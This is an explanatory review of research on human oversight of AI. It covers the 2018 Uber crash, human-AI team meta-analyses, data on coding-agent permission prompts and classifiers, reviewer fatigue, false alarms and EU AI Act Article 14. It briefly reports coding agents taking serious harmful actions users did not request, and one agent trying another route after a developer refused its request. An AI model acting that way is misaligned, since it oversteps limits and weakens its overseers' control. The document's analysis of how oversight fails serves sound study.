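Chiodo and colleagues sort failures into five categories and apply them to a fatal accident in March 2018, when an Uber test car hit a pedestrian. An employee sat at the wheel, ready to take over. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes without needing her to do anything. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision but spent the next 4.1 seconds classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It first warned the employee 0.2 seconds before impact, which is about the time a person needs to react. The employee had been looking down for almost six seconds, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

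| Category | What went wrong in the Uber crash |
|---|---|
| Machine | The software did not recognise a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk |
| Process and workflow | The driver had too little time to react, and the company had a poor safety culture |
| Interface between human and machine | The set-up allowed the driver to watch a video |
| Human | The driver was inattentive |
| Outside circumstances | The law did not hold the company accountable |

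One crash can't show how common each failure is. The researchers drew the categories from ethics consultations with start-ups between 2020 and 2022, which they compared with earlier literature, so the categories work better as a checklist than as a measure of risk. But they show how little "the human was in control" may mean, because a perfectly attentive driver would have had to notice the pedestrian without help from the car's warning.

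More interaction gives the person more power, but Chiodo and colleagues warn that people tire over a long exchange, that their biases can accumulate, and that many small questions can look like thorough supervision while barely affecting the result.

### Responsibility and explanation

Suppose a doctor approves a program's diagnosis, which turns out to be wrong. The doctor's part is easy to identify, but the record may not show why the program suggested the diagnosis. If the program instead asks the doctor 20 questions along the way, the record shows which symptoms they considered, but it is harder to tell which answer, or which step of the program, caused the mistake. Chiodo and colleagues call this an unavoidable trade-off between explaining a result and assigning responsibility for it.

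Their argument is conceptual, and "unavoidable" may be too strong. An investigator with a complete record could rerun the program with one answer changed and see whether the diagnosis changes. That would settle some cases, but in others the changed answer would lead the program to a question that nobody had asked the doctor, and the investigator would have to guess the reply.

The driver bore both the criminal and the civil liability for the Uber crash. Chiodo and colleagues want courts to avoid making the human a scapegoat, and point to British cases in which workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers had exposed them to it. The courts divided liability among the employers by each one's share of the exposure, although nobody could prove which exposure had caused the disease.

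### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. Both analyses use Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their typical spread. A positive value means the combination of human and AI did better.

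| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955, of which 171 include a test of the AI alone |
| Combination compared with the human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means the average human-AI combination does better than about 70% of people working alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone.

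The 2024 results depended heavily on whether the human or the AI was more skilled. *AutoAnalysis* doesn't report that split for the second comparison, but *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives the earlier figures. When the human was better, the combination beat both, with a g of +0.46. When the AI was better, adding the human lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone. This supports routing rules that consider the human's accuracy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the results also depended on the task, with combinations losing performance on decisions but gaining on creating content. It adds that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023.

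People may add little on the unfamiliar cases that a feedback loop mostly sends them, even though their help should be most valuable there. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues, who tested human-AI teams on examples unlike the AI's training data in three difficult tasks. The teams did no better than the AI alone.

People can rely on advice too little as well as too much. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgement. A radiologist and a program looking at the same scan share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between two separate tests.

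These averages don't directly measure a loop in which the system answers most cases and the human answers only the flagged ones. Such a loop divides the work, and Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where the human and AI had separate subtasks. They call this finding exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways. In the 2026 analysis, AI agents did the searching, selection and data extraction, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each stage.

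### How users supervise coding agents

Coding agents are language models that write software and run commands on a user's computer. Many ask for permission before each command, which makes the user the authority dozens or hundreds of times a day. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When the agent presents a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time.

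An approval rate of 97% doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is consistent with fatigue, although testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start.

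A classifier that Anthropic built to replace most of these requests blocked 937 of the same commands. The published figures give the overlap between the two:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Human refused | 137 | 6 |
| Human approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both the human reviewer and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands instead of the 937 stopped by the classifier alone, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

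Anthropic published these results to support a change to its own product. The testers also had no project of their own to protect, so real users might be more careful. But among real users' sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because a model graded the sessions and users weren't assigned to either mode at random.

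Many users stop reviewing individual commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and in over 40% by the time they have used the tool 750 times. Over roughly the same period, they also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. Experienced users seem to move from checking every step to watching for trouble, which may be just as safe if they notice the trouble in time.

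The agent also pauses by itself to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of its stops are to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic acknowledges that these counts don't show whether the agent asks at the right moments.

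*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with human review contributed in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request gave too little information (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the file could contain any instructions.

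Refusing a request may not be enough to enforce a limit either. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, and the agent then tried another approach. The developer couldn't tell whether the new approach still respected the limit.

### Why most alarms are false

As with rare novelties in active monitoring, false alarms can far outnumber real ones when errors are rare. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 is wrong, and the monitor flags 90% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones. Out of 100,000 outputs:

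| | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 4,995 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 94,905 |

The reviewer receives about 56 false alarms for each real one. Finding the 90 errors means checking every alarm, which takes more than 42 hours at 30 seconds each. Someone who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 98% of the time, so the reviewer learns from experience that alarms don't matter.

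Improving detection hardly helps. If the monitor caught 99% of errors, there would still be about 50 false alarms for each real one. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would bring the number down to between 5 and 6.

The 90% is also only the monitor's detection rate. If reviewers recognised errors as rarely as Anthropic's testers recognised dangerous commands, they would find about 15 of the 100 errors at the early rate of 17%, and 4 or 5 at the later rate of 5%. Reviewing flagged traffic signs is a different task, so the reviewers' rate could be much higher. But a guarantee that counts every flagged error as corrected assumes that their rate is 100%.

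Very rare alarms cause a different problem. The Uber driver had nothing to do for 19 minutes, then less than a quarter of a second to respond. Reducing the number of alarms therefore can't be the only goal for a system that needs a fast reaction.

### Correcting a system changes how people see it

People who correct a system also form an impression of how good it is, and may use that impression to decide how closely to check it. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) tested how reliable such impressions are in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*. They held the accuracy of simulated systems at 80% and asked participants to estimate it after each of three rounds.

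In the first experiment, 107 people reviewed 90 images in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. Some only stated whether each result was right, while others also deleted and redrew the boxes. The researchers falsely told participants in half the conditions that the system was learning from their answers. Participants' estimates of its accuracy fell between the first round and the third. Those who had redrawn boxes were more likely to think that the system had got worse. Being told that the system was learning made no significant difference.

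The other two experiments used a program that classified passages from history and computer-science textbooks and highlighted the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants could change the highlighted words, some could only correct the label and rate the words, and some believed they were just doing quality control. All three groups thought the program was improving, although it wasn't. This happened with 144 online workers and again with 94 students who saw the passages in varying order.

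Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting plain mistakes makes them more memorable, whereas discussing which words matter brings people's reasoning closer to the program's. The experiments also differed in other ways, including the type of material and the length of the task, so this explanation remains a hypothesis. They also claim in the abstract that correcting objective errors lowered trust and perceived accuracy. An earlier study by the same group found this, but the first experiment in the new paper found no significant difference in trust or perceived accuracy between the two kinds of feedback, even though it reused part of the earlier data.

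The finding about change over time is more secure. People saw a decline in one task and an improvement in the other, though neither had happened. This matters for a feedback loop because a supervisor who relaxes when the system seems to be learning may be wrong about the improvement.

### Asking less often

One way to deal with reviewer fatigue is a query budget, like the one in the active-monitoring experiments. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a coding agent's reviewer getting tired. The reviewer makes no mistakes on the first C requests. After that, the chance of spotting a dangerous action falls by 2 percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%. With C = 25, that chance is 60% after 45 requests and 20% after 65.

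Turan used 125 deliberately difficult actions and an automatic guard that sent those above a chosen risk score to the reviewer. If the guard sends too few actions, it lets dangerous ones through, but if it sends too many, the reviewer gets tired and lets dangerous ones through as well.

| Requests before fatigue begins | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed when everything is sent |
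|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In this model, asking about every action is less safe than asking about two-thirds of them. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, and no human took part. Anthropic's experiment supports the direction of the curve but not its starting point, since the testers caught only about 17% even when fresh. Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to an earlier method, FALCON, and the idea of limited capacity to another, DeCCaF.

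A budget helps only if the system ranks the alarms well, because the budget doesn't improve the monitor's choice of questions. In the base-rate example, a reviewer with time for 500 of the 5,085 alarms would see only about 9 of the 90 flagged errors if the alarms came in random order.

Designers could also ask people about larger decisions. People rejected 39% of plans and 3% of commands, which suggests that they think harder about plans, although some may have rejected a plan because they changed their minds rather than because they found an error. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends letting low-risk actions proceed, requiring approval for risky ones and forbidding some outright. It also recommends making actions reversible, so that developers don't have to catch every problem in advance. Only 20% of the developers it studied logged or audited what their agents did. *Do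 User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares approving each action with applying reusable rules that people without a software background write in plain language.

### Adding reviewers

If each reviewer independently catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, two together catch 25%, five catch 52%, and it takes 16 to catch 90%. The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a command that looks harmless to one person probably looks harmless to the next.

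Anthropic's figures show how much this can matter, even when one reviewer is a human and the other is a program. If the testers' refusals had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, but they refused only 6. A second reviewer may therefore add much less than the multiplication suggests. Both may also check less carefully if each relies on the other.

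Reviewers can also disagree about what counts as an error. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic one considered 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. If real reviewers differed this much, a system that needs one right answer would need a policy on how much risk to accept, as well as a way to average out mistakes.

### Explaining the request

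In a 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from an AI in experiments where it explained its output. This is a correlation across experiments, and they don't report a similar link between explanations and the human and AI together doing better than either alone. An explanation can make a person more willing to accept advice without making them better at recognising bad advice.

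More information can also give people more to read, and *Let the Agent Do It?* finds that greater transparency doesn't always make supervision easier. For coding agents, a short description of an action's consequences may be more useful than an account of the agent's reasoning. For example, a request could state that a command will delete 340 files, rather than show only the command. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes testing whether such previews help people make better decisions or only make them more confident.

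### Treating an answer as evidence

A system can also allow for the possibility that its authority is wrong. Learning to defer does this when it estimates the human's accuracy from past decisions. The same approach shows how little an approval may be worth. Suppose 1 command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a reviewer approves 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones. After an approval, the probability that the command is dangerous is

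(0.001 × 0.864) / (0.001 × 0.864 + 0.999 × 0.97) = 0.00089.

The risk has fallen from 1 in 1,000 to about 0.9 in 1,000. A framework that treats the approval as final would store the command as safe and perhaps stop requesting approval for similar ones, while one that models this reviewer would barely change its risk estimate.

Like learning to defer, this requires cases where the right answer is already known. Engineers could obtain them by planting harmless test cases among the real requests, as Anthropic's researchers did. Those cases take up some of the reviewer's time, and a rate measured in the morning may not hold in the afternoon. An accurate model of the reviewer can only show that the system needs a different safeguard; it doesn't make the reviewer any better.

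### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many used in employment, law enforcement and biometric identification. Providers must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must be proportionate to the risk and the system's autonomy.

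The people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. Article 14 also requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

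Chiodo and colleagues argue that trivial monitoring can't satisfy the word "effectively", because a person with no influence on a result doesn't oversee it. They criticise the Act for not specifying which arrangement would be enough, and recommend that the law require that the human be asked at least some questions during the process. The evidence on fatigue is a reason for caution, since a provider could meet that requirement by sending hundreds of requests that nobody reads. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. A test with planted errors would show more directly whether supervision is effective.

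These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 had postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to EU safety legislation.
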